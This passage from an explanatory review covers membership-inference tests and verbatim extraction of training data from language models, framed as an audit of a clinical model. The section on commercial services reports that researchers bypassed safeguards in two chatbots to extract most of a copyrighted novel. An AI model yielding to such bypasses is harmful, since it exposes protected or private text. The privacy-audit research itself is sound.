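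In the table above, the larger models were also trained on more data, so the effects of model size and amount of data can't be separated. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of every size on the same set of about 8 million texts, LiRA identified more members as the models grew. A larger model has more room to store details of each text.

Among 140-million-parameter models trained for one epoch on different amounts of data, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 for both the smallest and largest datasets. The smallest dataset did not give the strongest signal, possibly because one epoch on so little data involves very few training steps.

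Repetition had a clearer effect on AUC. One pass over a full dataset gave a 44-million-parameter model an AUC of 0.620, while two passes over half of it gave 0.744 with the same total amount of training. Over ten epochs, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. But repetition did not much improve the test at very low false-positive rates, where later epochs sometimes did worse than earlier ones.

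In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of data by measuring how much a model can store. They defined memorization through compression, so a model has memorized a text to the extent that the text takes fewer bits to encode with that model's help than with general knowledge of the language alone. They used a larger model trained on much more text to represent that general knowledge.

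The first experiments used sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so any compression had to come from memorization. The models stored more bits as the dataset grew, until they reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can store about 450 megabytes.

With real text, the models also memorized individual sequences until the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, they relied more on patterns common to many sequences. They memorized less of each sequence, their loss on new text fell, and a plain loss threshold became a less effective membership test. Morris and colleagues used results from small models to fit a curve that predicts the test's F1 score from a model's capacity and the amount of data, then checked the curve on larger models. F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate and is about 0.5 for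 guessing.

| Predicted score | Sequences used, 124 million parameters | Observed score | Sequences used, 1.56 billion parameters | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.5 million | 0.98 | 18.9 million | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 6.1 million | 0.66 | 76.8 million | 0.71 |
| 0.55 | 13.6 million | 0.53 | 170.7 million | 0.55 |

The larger model had about 12.6 times as many parameters, and it needed about 12.6 times as many sequences to reach the same predicted score. So the predicted score depends mainly on the amount of data per parameter. With sequences of 64 tokens, the last row comes to about 7 tokens per parameter. Current language models train on 100 or more, and at that ratio the curve predicts that membership tests do no better than guessing.

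This prediction applies only to a loss threshold and an average record. It doesn't rule out success with stronger tests or on the rare, heavily memorized records in Feldman's long tail. In the experiments, repetition also changes with dataset size. The small models trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, enough to go through a dataset of 4 million sequences about 500 times. A smaller dataset would have been repeated even more, which probably explains part of the very high scores at the top of the table.

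Larger models and more training data both tend to improve predictions on new text, but a larger model trained on the same data is easier to test for membership, while the same model trained on much more data is usually harder to test. Better generalization is therefore a poor guide by itself to how well membership tests will work. An auditor learns more from asking how much text the company used per parameter and how often the model trained on each document.

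### A language model and its twin

In all these experiments, the researchers trained their own models from scratch, mostly at small scale. Banaei and colleagues instead ran a controlled experiment on part of the official training of a released model, OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a "mid-training" stage. It has published the data, the code and the random seed that fixes the data's order, so outsiders can repeat the mid-training stage almost exactly.

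The researchers collected 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and were similar in length and in how well the model already predicted them. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. The researchers then repeated Ai2's mid-training run from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2 percent of the original chunks of text with the chosen documents. Ai2's original run, without those documents, served as the control, or "twin".

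This design fixes both problems that had made earlier results hard to interpret. Because of the coin flip, members and non-members differ only by chance, and the twin shows how well nearly the same model predicts each document without having trained on it. For the main results, the researchers used 4,832 pairs of documents that the model trained on at most once. They had discarded any document that shared a run of 40 or more words with any of Ai2's training data.

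For each document *d*, they computed a gain:

gain(*d*) = log-likelihood per token under the new model − log-likelihood per token under the twin

They then subtracted the held-out document's gain from the inserted document's gain in each pair. On average, a single exposure added 0.0221 nats per token, making each token about 2 percent more probable. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4 percent of pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

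The reference ratio was still of little use for judging a single document. With the twin as the reference model, it had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. At that rate, if one candidate document in twenty were a member, only 17 percent of the documents it flagged would be members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent it caught 0.19 percent of members, hardly better than guessing. The effect varied too much, with a standard deviation within pairs of 0.0309 nats, which is larger than the average effect.

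No real auditor has an exact twin. The study also tried the references that an outsider might get:

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 0.566 | 1.6% | – |
| Published model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Ai2's run on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
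| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Without a reference, a plain loss threshold had an AUC of 0.519 and Min-K% had 0.527. These tests mostly measure how difficult a text is, and the matching had removed differences in difficulty. This supports Duan and colleagues' finding that such tests were close to useless, but not the stronger conclusion that training leaves nothing to detect. As a reference, the run with another order did almost as well as the twin, but it used exactly the same data mixture, which few outsiders could reproduce.

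Some kinds of document were much easier to detect than others. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind, the test with the twin caught 52 percent of StackExchange posts but only 5.5 percent of full arXiv papers, both at 1 percent false positives. A single exposure had almost the same average effect on both, but the posts were short and often formulaic, and their gains varied much less, so a small shift was easier to detect. Adjusting each document's score for its estimated noise raised the share caught across all kinds of document from 16.5 to 31.4 percent.

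This complicates the earlier account that unusual records were the most exposed. A routine hospital letter might be detectable because the model's loss on it is so steady. But the auditor would need a reference model that is very close to a twin, as well as other letters of the same kind to set the threshold. The test caught just 2.8 percent of members when it used the published model from before mid-training as the reference, with separate thresholds and no noise adjustment.

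### One document or a whole collection

The last column of that table is much more encouraging for an auditor. It gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The reason so few are enough is that random variation partly cancels when the auditor averages over many documents. If *d* is the average difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation, the number needed is about

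*n* ≈ ((1.64 + 0.84) / *d*)²

Here 1.64 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With the twin, *d* was 0.71, which gives 12.2, rounded up to 13 pairs. A publisher with hundreds of articles could therefore have a good case when the author of one article has none. The same is true of a hospital and a single patient.

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) had already applied this principle to language models by combining scores from many paragraphs to test whole documents and datasets. They reported success on both pretrained and fine-tuned models.

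Pooling only works if the comparison documents are truly similar, because training on some documents also changes a model's predictions on others. Banaei and colleagues call this effect spillover, a form of generalization that can look just like membership. In the twin study, arXiv papers that neither model had trained on gained 0.0421 nats per token because the new model had trained on other arXiv papers. A paper gained less, 0.0232 nats relative to its partner, from being in the training data itself.

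A larger collection does not fix the problem. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers the model had never trained on with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9 percent of the time. An auditor who compared a hospital's letters with letters from elsewhere could wrongly conclude that the company had trained on them when it had trained only on other letters from that hospital.

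Spillover was also uneven, affecting some unseen documents much more than others. This unevenness makes up much of the noise in a test on a single document, and it remains even with an excellent reference model. The researchers inserted thousands of documents at once, with most of the text from arXiv, so their experiment may contain more of this noise than one that added a single document.

Even a difference in file format can mislead a test. For 278 pairs of papers, the researchers inserted text from the LaTeX source of one paper and held out text from the PDF of the other. Scores from the twin, which had trained on neither, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84. When both groups were scored in the same format, the AUC dropped to about 0.5. The researchers could catch the error because they had assigned the papers by coin flip and had a twin for comparison. Most auditors have neither,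 which is one reason a high score does not yet prove that a model trained on a text.

### Repeats, forgetting and later training

Web pages and news stories often appear in many copies, so Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers more than once. The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies:

| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Members caught at 1% false positives |
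|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

Each row with repeats is based on only about 100 pairs, so the detection rates are rough. They still look very different from those of Hayes and colleagues, who found that extra epochs raised the AUC but not the detection rate at very low false-positive rates. Hayes and colleagues repeated the whole dataset, while the twin study repeated only the documents under test, which may have made those documents stand out more. If the patient's letter was in the data eight times because several doctors had received copies, she would have a far better chance of showing that it was there than if it appeared only once.

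Models also partly forget documents as training continues. The researchers compared saved versions of the two models throughout mid-training, which took 23,852 updates. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, the effect peaked at 0.084 nats, and 21 percent of that remained at the end. For documents inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at only 0.022 nats, but 82 percent remained. Both groups ended at about 0.018 nats. Later documents changed the model less because the learning rate fell steadily to zero, but their effect also had less time to fade.

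Someone looking only at the finished model would have seen no sign of forgetting. With a different learning-rate schedule, the two effects would not cancel as closely. Hayes and colleagues, for example, found that texts from near the end of training were easier to detect.

Forgetting must have been even more severe for most of OLMo's earlier training data. An effect of 0.0221 nats is about 0.032 bits per token. If each of the 4 trillion tokens before mid-training had an effect that size, the total would be about 128 billion bits. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, a model with a billion parameters can hold only 3.6 billion bits. The twin study's figures therefore probably overstate how well membership tests would work on documents from the main part of training, which Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat.

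Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually train the model further on example conversations, human preferences and problems with checkable answers. Banaei and colleagues applied Ai2's full recipe for these steps to both models. Afterwards, 89 percent of the average effect remained, and the AUC had fallen from 0.767 to 0.697. The share of members caught at a 1 percent false positive rate stayed low, at 4.7 percent.

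The later training changed which documents were easy to detect. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after this training was only 0.32, and the AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745. So the evidence about a collection mostly remains, but a document that was easy to detect in the original model may not be easy to detect in the chatbot that customers use.

### Tests that use only text

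All the tests above need token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Some newer tests need only the model's text output. An n-gram coverage test has the model continue a document from its opening several times, then counts how many word sequences in the continuations also occur in the rest of the document. Pop Quiz turns a document into multiple-choice questions and treats correct answers as a sign that the document was in the training data.

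The choice of non-members matters as much here as it did for the older benchmarks. For example, a test might compare famous old novels with books published after the model's training data ended. The model may have trained on reviews, study guides and quotations of the old novels, so it could continue them or answer questions about them without having trained on the books themselves. Its training data would contain no such material about the new books. A high score would then show that the model knows more about the old novels, but not that it trained on the books themselves.

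A fairer experiment would, like the twin study, randomly choose which of two similar documents goes into the training data and then quiz the model on both in the same way. Date-based results for n-gram coverage or Pop Quiz can't replace such an experiment, however high the AUC. Hospital letters pose a similar problem. A question about the usual dose of an HIV drug tests medical knowledge, and even the answer to a question about one patient's treatment may be predictable.

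### Fine-tuned models

A company might also make its clinical model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. This generally makes an auditor's job much easier, because fine-tuning often involves several passes over the data, and there may be little or no later training to weaken the traces the data leaves in the model. Those traces can be strong. A model that Ronaghi and colleagues further trained on family-practice notes reproduced long runs of text from patients' records.

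The model before fine-tuning is an obvious choice of reference if the auditor can get it. Used alone, it can lead to the same error as the published checkpoint in the twin study, because fine-tuning on a hospital's letters improves predictions on all letters from that hospital, including those the company never had. To tell whether the company trained on the patient's letter, the auditor needs comparable letters that were definitely not in the training data, or a reference model fine-tuned on similar letters without hers.

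Training such a reference model is much more feasible here than for a model trained from scratch. Fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand letters takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training, so an auditor with the original model and a supply of similar letters could train dozens of reference models and run LiRA in full.

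## What access to the weights adds to a membership test

An auditor who has the clinical model's weights can't do worse than one who has only token probabilities, because he can always ignore the weights, but it's less clear whether he can do better. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) proved that under certain assumptions the best possible membership test needs only the loss. For several years this result discouraged researchers from looking for a better test that uses the weights.

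### Why the loss might be enough

Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of training ending with a particular set of weights θ depends only on the total loss of those weights over the training data:

P(θ) ∝ exp( −total training loss of θ / *T* )

Weights with a low training loss are more likely than weights with a high one. The "temperature" *T* controls how much more likely, and a higher temperature means more randomness. The rest of the argument takes three steps:

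1. The total loss is a sum over records, so the exponential is a product with one factor for each record. The letter's factor is exp(−ℓ/*T*), where ℓ is the model's loss on the letter.
2. The auditor compares the probability of these weights if the company trained with the letter and if it trained without it. Every other record contributes the same factor in both cases, so those factors cancel.
3. The letter's own factor remains, along with a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. That constant is the average of the same factor over models trained without the letter.

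Taking logarithms gives

log-likelihood ratio = (τ − ℓ) / *T*

where τ = −*T* log( average of exp(−ℓ′/*T*) ), and ℓ′ is the loss on the letter in a model trained without it. In effect, τ is the typical loss on the letter among models that have never seen it. The target model's weights enter the formula only through ℓ, so its gradients and activations add nothing.

Suppose *T* is 0.1 and three models trained without the letter have losses of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 on it. Then τ is about 2.97. If the target model's loss is 2.90, the log-likelihood ratio is about 0.69, which doubles the odds of membership. An auditor who started at 10 percent should now be at about 18 percent. (A full calculation also averages over what he doesn't know about the rest of the training data.)

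"Black-box" access in this theorem includes the loss, so access to the model's text output alone is not enough. The auditor also needs an estimate of τ, which usually means training reference models. An auditor who uses a plain loss threshold assumes that τ is the same for every record, while the reference ratio and LiRA adjust for each record's difficulty.

The theorem is still useful for designing tests. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) used its framework to build a black-box test that matched or beat LiRA with much less computation. This is good evidence that the formula uses the loss efficiently, but it doesn't settle whether the weights contain more information about membership than the loss does.

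### Why ordinary training breaks the assumption

*Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) argues that they do, because developers do not train models the way the theorem assumes. The assumed distribution can arise when training adds carefully chosen random noise at each step and shrinks the steps towards zero. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of records. The steps stay fairly large, training stops after a limited number of them, and the noise comes from the choice of batches.

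This changes which weights are likely. For example, suppose the training loss forms a valley that is steep in one direction and a hundred times flatter in another. A model 0.1 units up the steep side has the same loss as a model 1 unit along the flat direction. Under the 2019 assumption, the two are equally likely. In the formula Suri and colleagues derive for stochastic gradient descent, the main term depends on the distance from the bottom of the valley, so the closer model is much more likely. An auditor cannot distinguish the two models from the loss alone.

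To measure that distance, he needs the gradient and the Hessian, a table of how the gradient changes as each weight changes. Both require white-box access. The best test compares how far the model is from where training would have settled with the letter in the training data with how far it is from where training would have settled without it.

This derivation assumes that the valley is a smooth bowl and that training has settled in it, but a language model that sees most of its data once may never reach that state. It also assumes that removing one record barely changes the bowl's shape or lowest point. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold unless the record is an outlier, but membership tests often detect outliers best.

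### The Inverse Hessian Attack

Suri and colleagues turned their formula into a test called the Inverse Hessian Attack. Its score for a record is

score = ℓ / (1 + μ) − ( *I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃ + *I*₄ ) / λ

Here λ is the learning rate and μ is the momentum, a setting that carries part of each training step over into the next. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of the Hessian gives the shift in the weights that the gradient calls for, allowing for curvature. Call this shift *b* for the letter and *a* for the rest of the training data. With *n* records, and leaving out factors close to one, the terms are:

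| Term | Approximate formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | – | The loss on the letter |
| *I*₁ | ‖*b*‖² / *n* | The size of the shift that the letter calls for |
| *I*₂ | 2 *a* · *b* | How far the letter's shift points the same way as the shift for the other records |
| *I*₃, *I*₄ | – | Corrections for weight decay, a penalty on large weights |

*I*₂ matters most. When training with the letter has settled, the letter's pull on the weights balances the pull of all the other records, so the shifts *a* and *b* point in opposite directions. This makes *I*₂ negative, which raises the score. If the company trained without the letter, the other records balance among themselves, and there is no reason for *a* and *b* to point in opposite directions.

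The loss enters the score with a plus sign, even though a low loss should suggest membership. Suri and colleagues argue informally that the other terms outweigh the loss term, so the score still falls as the loss rises.

They tried the test on very small models. The largest gain came on a dataset of shopping records, where a network with about 22,500 weights had to sort purchases into 100 categories. The other two models classified images of handwritten digits and clothes. Random halves of each dataset served as members and non-members, so the comparison was fair. The table gives the AUC, followed by the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent:

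| Test | Purchases | Digits | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.531; 0.00% | 0.500; 0.09% | 0.507; 0.10% |
| LiRA | 0.644; 0.98% | 0.568; 0.63% | 0.578; 0.63% |
| Inverse Hessian Attack | 0.703; 7.52% | 0.542; 0.51% | 0.594; 0.89% |

On the purchase data, the new test identified more than seven times as many members as LiRA. It was slightly better than LiRA on the clothes data and slightly worse on the digits. In a version of the purchase experiment with less training data, *I*₁ alone identified 0.09 percent of members at the strict threshold and *I*₂ alone 0.70 percent, but the two together identified 16.7 percent. *I*₃ and *I*₄ made no difference.

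In the two purchase experiments, the model's test accuracy rose from 84 to 90 percent with more training data. The share of members caught at the strict threshold fell from 19 to 7.5 percent for the Inverse Hessian Attack, and from 2.8 to 1.0 percent for LiRA. Access to the weights made the audit stronger at both accuracy levels but did not stop the decline.

### What the attack costs

For the small purchase network, the attack took less time than LiRA. Computing the Hessian took 43 minutes and each record then took a fraction of a second, while training LiRA's reference models took 192 minutes. But the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, which is about 500 million entries for this network and a billion billion for a language model with a billion weights. An approximation that avoids storing the Hessian gave almost identical results, but it took 85 seconds per record even on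 the small network.

The attack also needs every other record in the training data to compute *a*. When Suri and colleagues supplied a random 90 percent of those records in the smaller purchase experiment, the share of members caught at the strict threshold fell from 19 to 4 percent. With 20 percent of the records, the share was 0.1 percent, no better than guessing. A developer can meet this requirement when checking how exposed its own data are. A patient's expert usually can't, and if he had the complete training data, he could search it for the patient's record instead of running a membership test.

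Some of the attack's advantage might come from those extra records rather than from the weights. To check, the researchers gave a loss-based test the same information by training 100 reference models for each record on all the other training records. This test had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the Inverse Hessian Attack, which supports their view that the weights themselves help. But a version of LiRA with the same extra information did much worse than ordinary LiRA, with an AUC of 0.633 compared with 0.767. Extra information should not weaken a well-designed test, so the loss-based tests in this comparison could probably have been better. Suri and colleagues say the size of the gap between the best white-box and black-box tests remains unknown.

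Results on a somewhat larger, four-layer network were mixed. The attack's AUC was at first 0.691, well below LiRA's 0.843. Changing a constant that keeps the Hessian invertible raised the AUC to 0.768, and the attack then caught 12 percent of members at the strict threshold, compared with 9 percent for LiRA. The researchers don't yet know how to choose that constant before an audit.

The attack may be worth adding to a loss-based test even where its overall score is no better. In the smaller purchase experiment, the attack and LiRA often disagreed about which members to flag. If both tests flagged a record, that would be stronger evidence of membership than if only one did.

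### Probing a model's activations and gradients

Other tests use the weights without computing a full Hessian. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same activations as the image being tested. It then runs an existing gradient-based membership test on the synthetic image. This process is meant to exaggerate small differences in how a network represents members and non-members.

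They tested four image classifiers, using held-out photographs from the same collection as non-members. On the CIFAR-10 images, the results were as follows, with the best of four other white-box tests for comparison:

| Classifier | Training / test accuracy | AUC, best other test | AUC, LeakBoost | Members caught at 1% false positives, best other test | LeakBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-4 | 72% / 68% | 0.534 | 0.811 | 1.0% | 11.8% |
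| AlexNet | 94% / 80% | 0.578 | 0.885 | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| DenseNet | 99% / 90% | 0.558 | 0.546 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% / 89% | 0.586 | 0.530 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

ViT-4 has the smallest generalization gap of the four models, and the other tests did little better than guessing on it. LeakBoost's gain on this model suggests that activations and gradients can reveal membership when outputs barely do. But ViT-4 is also the least accurate of the four. LeakBoost gained little or nothing on the two classifiers with about 90 percent test accuracy, which are closer to what a developer would release.

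The method also needs some known members. Taub and colleagues chose its settings for each model using 2,000 images from the training data and 2,000 from outside it. Their comparison did not include LiRA, so it doesn't show whether white-box access would beat a good set of reference models.

*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover et al., 2026) applies a related idea to language models. The auditor takes a question and its answer, changes the weights by one step in the direction that makes the answer less likely, and measures how the loss, the score for the correct token and the internal activations change. A simple classifier, trained on known members and non-members, uses these measurements to predict whether the example was in the training data. The paper reports AUCs from 0.90 to almost 1.00 on three models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters.

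These figures are weak evidence that the method detects membership. Before the test, Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the members to make them memorize the facts. The non-members were questions about events after the model's original training, or questions paired with false answers. A model that has learned from other sources that Paris is the capital of France will treat "Lyon" differently from the true answer, whether or not the question was in its fine-tuning data. The comparison was evidently easy, since Min-K%, which did little better than guessing in the twin study, reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.90 here.

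The researchers also give one example that comes closer to a fair test. They asked where the Eiffel Tower is, using some models that had been fine-tuned on that fact and some that had not. One measure of internal change was about 0.99 in the first group and below 0.1 in the second. Across the main dataset, however, the same measure was lower on average for members than for non-members. A larger experiment of this kind, with many facts assigned at random, would be much more informative.

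### Tests on large pretrained models

Researchers have also run white-box tests on large models as released, without first fine-tuning them on the members. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. It measures how attention patterns change from layer to layer, and how they shift in response to dropped words, replaced words or unrelated text added at the start. A classifier trained on labelled examples then combines these measurements.

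On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages, the test had an AUC of about 0.98 for a 66-billion-parameter model. But WikiMIA separates members from non-members by date, so the classifier may have learned to recognize newer text rather than membership.

MIMIR is a better benchmark because it draws both groups from the same sources. On its web pages, Zaree and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71 for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 0.52 to 0.54 for a loss-based test. This is the most promising result for white-box access to a pretrained language model, because the loss scores suggest that the two groups were about equally difficult.

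The results on computer code are harder to believe. The attention test had an AUC of 0.99 or more, but the loss-based test also reached 0.86 to 0.88, far above what it achieves in fair experiments. This suggests that the members and non-members probably differed in some way besides whether the model was trained on them. Removing duplicates from the training data left the attention test's score on code at 0.99. Zaree and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates is a weak defence, but the same result would appear if the classifier were detecting differences between the texts themselves.

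A simple check would be to run the whole procedure on a model trained on neither group, as Banaei and colleagues did when they found the file-format error in the twin study. If the attention test still told the groups apart, it would be measuring something other than membership.

In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used gradients instead. For each text, they measured how large the gradients were, where in the network the largest ones were and how concentrated they were, then trained a classifier on 30 percent of the labelled texts. On models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, the classifier's AUC was 0.90 to 0.96 on WikiMIA but only 0.57 to 0.59 on MIMIR's web pages. The best output-based tests reached 0.52 to 0.57 on those pages.

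They also trained the classifier on one benchmark and tested it on another. Its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.66 on WikiMIA, and from 0.97 to 0.68 on a set of scientific papers. This suggests that membership affects the gradients differently in different datasets. An auditor would therefore need texts that are known to be in the training data and closely resemble the patient's letter. For a commercial model, only the developer may be able to supply them.

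Some of the difficulty would remain even if an auditor could read the weights perfectly. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, while a lightly edited copy of a private text may no longer count as a member. If the company trained on another hospital's reworded copy of the letter, the weights could contain real traces of her letter even though its exact text was never in the training data.

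White-box tests can therefore be stronger than loss-based ones in theory, but the theory doesn't establish by how much. On a network with 22,500 weights, and with almost complete knowledge of the training data, a white-box test caught 7.5 percent of members at a strict threshold, compared with 1 percent for LiRA. None of these experiments shows how much of the lost power the weights restore for large pretrained models, because none compares randomly assigned members and non-members. The twin study's pairs of documents would allow such a comparison. On those pairs, the loss-based test caught only 3.8 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, even with an almost ideal reference model. Until a white-box test does better on pairs like those, the most dependable benefit of having the weights is that the auditor can compute the exact loss when the company's service returns only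 text.

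## What a model's verbatim text shows about its training data

An auditor who gets only text from the company's service can still test whether the model reproduces the patient's letter. If he enters the opening and the model continues with her drug list, word for word, that is often better evidence that the letter was in the training data than any membership score. But a model can also reproduce a passage because it is common or easy to predict, so the auditor has to work out why the text matched.

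### How researchers measure extraction

In the usual measurement, a researcher splits 100 tokens of training text in half and gives the model the first 50, the prefix. The model then continues the text, always choosing the most probable next token. If its next 50 tokens exactly match the second half of the original, the suffix, the passage counts as extracted.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) use "completion" to mean that a model produces the right suffix, whether or not anyone has confirmed that the passage was in the training data. Without the company's data, the patient's expert can observe only a completion.

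A yes-or-no result also leaves out how often the model produces the suffix. Most services choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different text each time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured the probability of the whole suffix, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

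P(suffix | prefix) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first suffix token given the prefix, *p*₂ is the probability of the second given everything before it, and so on. Suppose the model gives each token in a 50-token drug list a probability of 90 percent. The probability of the whole list is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, and someone would need 194 attempts on average to get it. Small changes in the token probabilities make an enormous difference:

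| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 70,000 |
| 50% | 0.00000000000009% | 1,100 trillion |

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its suffix has a probability of at least 0.1 percent, or about 87 percent per token. An auditor with access to token probabilities can calculate this in a single pass, without generating any text. An auditor with text-only access has to sample repeatedly, and needs about 2.3/*p* attempts for a 90 percent chance of seeing a suffix of probability *p* at least once. For the drug list, that is roughly 450 attempts.

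### Model size and extractable text

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and others reported in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models reproduce more of their training text, and that text with many copies in the training data is easier to extract. Later experiments produced similar results. Liu and colleagues trained four models on the same 33.6 billion tokens of web pages, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether it produced the next 25. The smallest model, with about 350 million parameters, completed 76,648 passages, while the largest, with 2.8 billion, completed 175,813.

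Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, so the increase might come from generalization rather than memorization. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) ruled this out by training models on random data, as Morris and colleagues had done. The dataset was 100,000 strings of 100 bits each. The number of strings the models memorized still grew roughly in proportion to their size, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

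The larger models also needed fewer repetitions to memorize a string. When the researchers replaced all the strings partway through training, the models memorized the new set faster than the first. The largest single-layer model memorized some new strings after training on them once. These models trained only on random strings, and a string counted as memorized once the model predicted 90 percent of its bits, so the rates may not apply to ordinary text. They still show that a larger model can memorize more even when it has nothing to generalize from.

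### Whole books from open-weight models

Averages over random passages reveal little about any one document, so Cooper and colleagues examined individual books. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters and calculated the suffix probability at each position. They then measured how much of each book fell within at least one suffix whose probability exceeded a chosen threshold.

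Here are the results for two books and three models, all trained on Books3:

| Model | Book | Share of book in suffixes with probability of at least 1% | Of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
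| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

*Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all three models, yet almost none of it can be extracted. An auditor who fails to extract a text therefore has little reason to conclude that the developer didn't use it.

Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. Only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but the model had memorized a few books, such as *1984*, almost completely. The researchers picked half of the books on purpose, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the sample can't show how common heavily memorized books are in Books3.

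The results also depend on how much text the auditor supplies. About 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes.

An auditor who tests a model on short suffixes has to supply a new piece of the original each time, so these tests don't prove that anyone could recover a complete book. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book (similarity 0.992 out of 1), and most of the differences were in formatting.

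### Books from commercial services

Commercial services are harder to test because they usually return only text and have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted works. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four of them in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. Their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

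| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a bypass. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run about $2.44. The settings differed between services, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they had memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but that refusal doesn't show what else its weights contain.

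*Harry Potter* was again an extreme case. For the eleven copyrighted books that Ahmed and colleagues targeted, most experiments recovered 10 percent or less. They mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, so a random selection would probably have given lower figures. Some of the other output followed a book's plot and used its characters' names but didn't copy its wording, and they did not count that as extraction.

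The main result for an audit is that an outsider with text-only access could recover thousands of consecutive words from a commercial service. Membership tests, by contrast, struggle to identify a single document even with token probabilities.

### Completions of text the model never saw

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether a completion shows that a passage was in the training data:

1. They trained a model and found the passages it completed word for word.
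2. They removed those passages from the training data.
3. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left.
4. They checked whether the new model still completed the removed passages.

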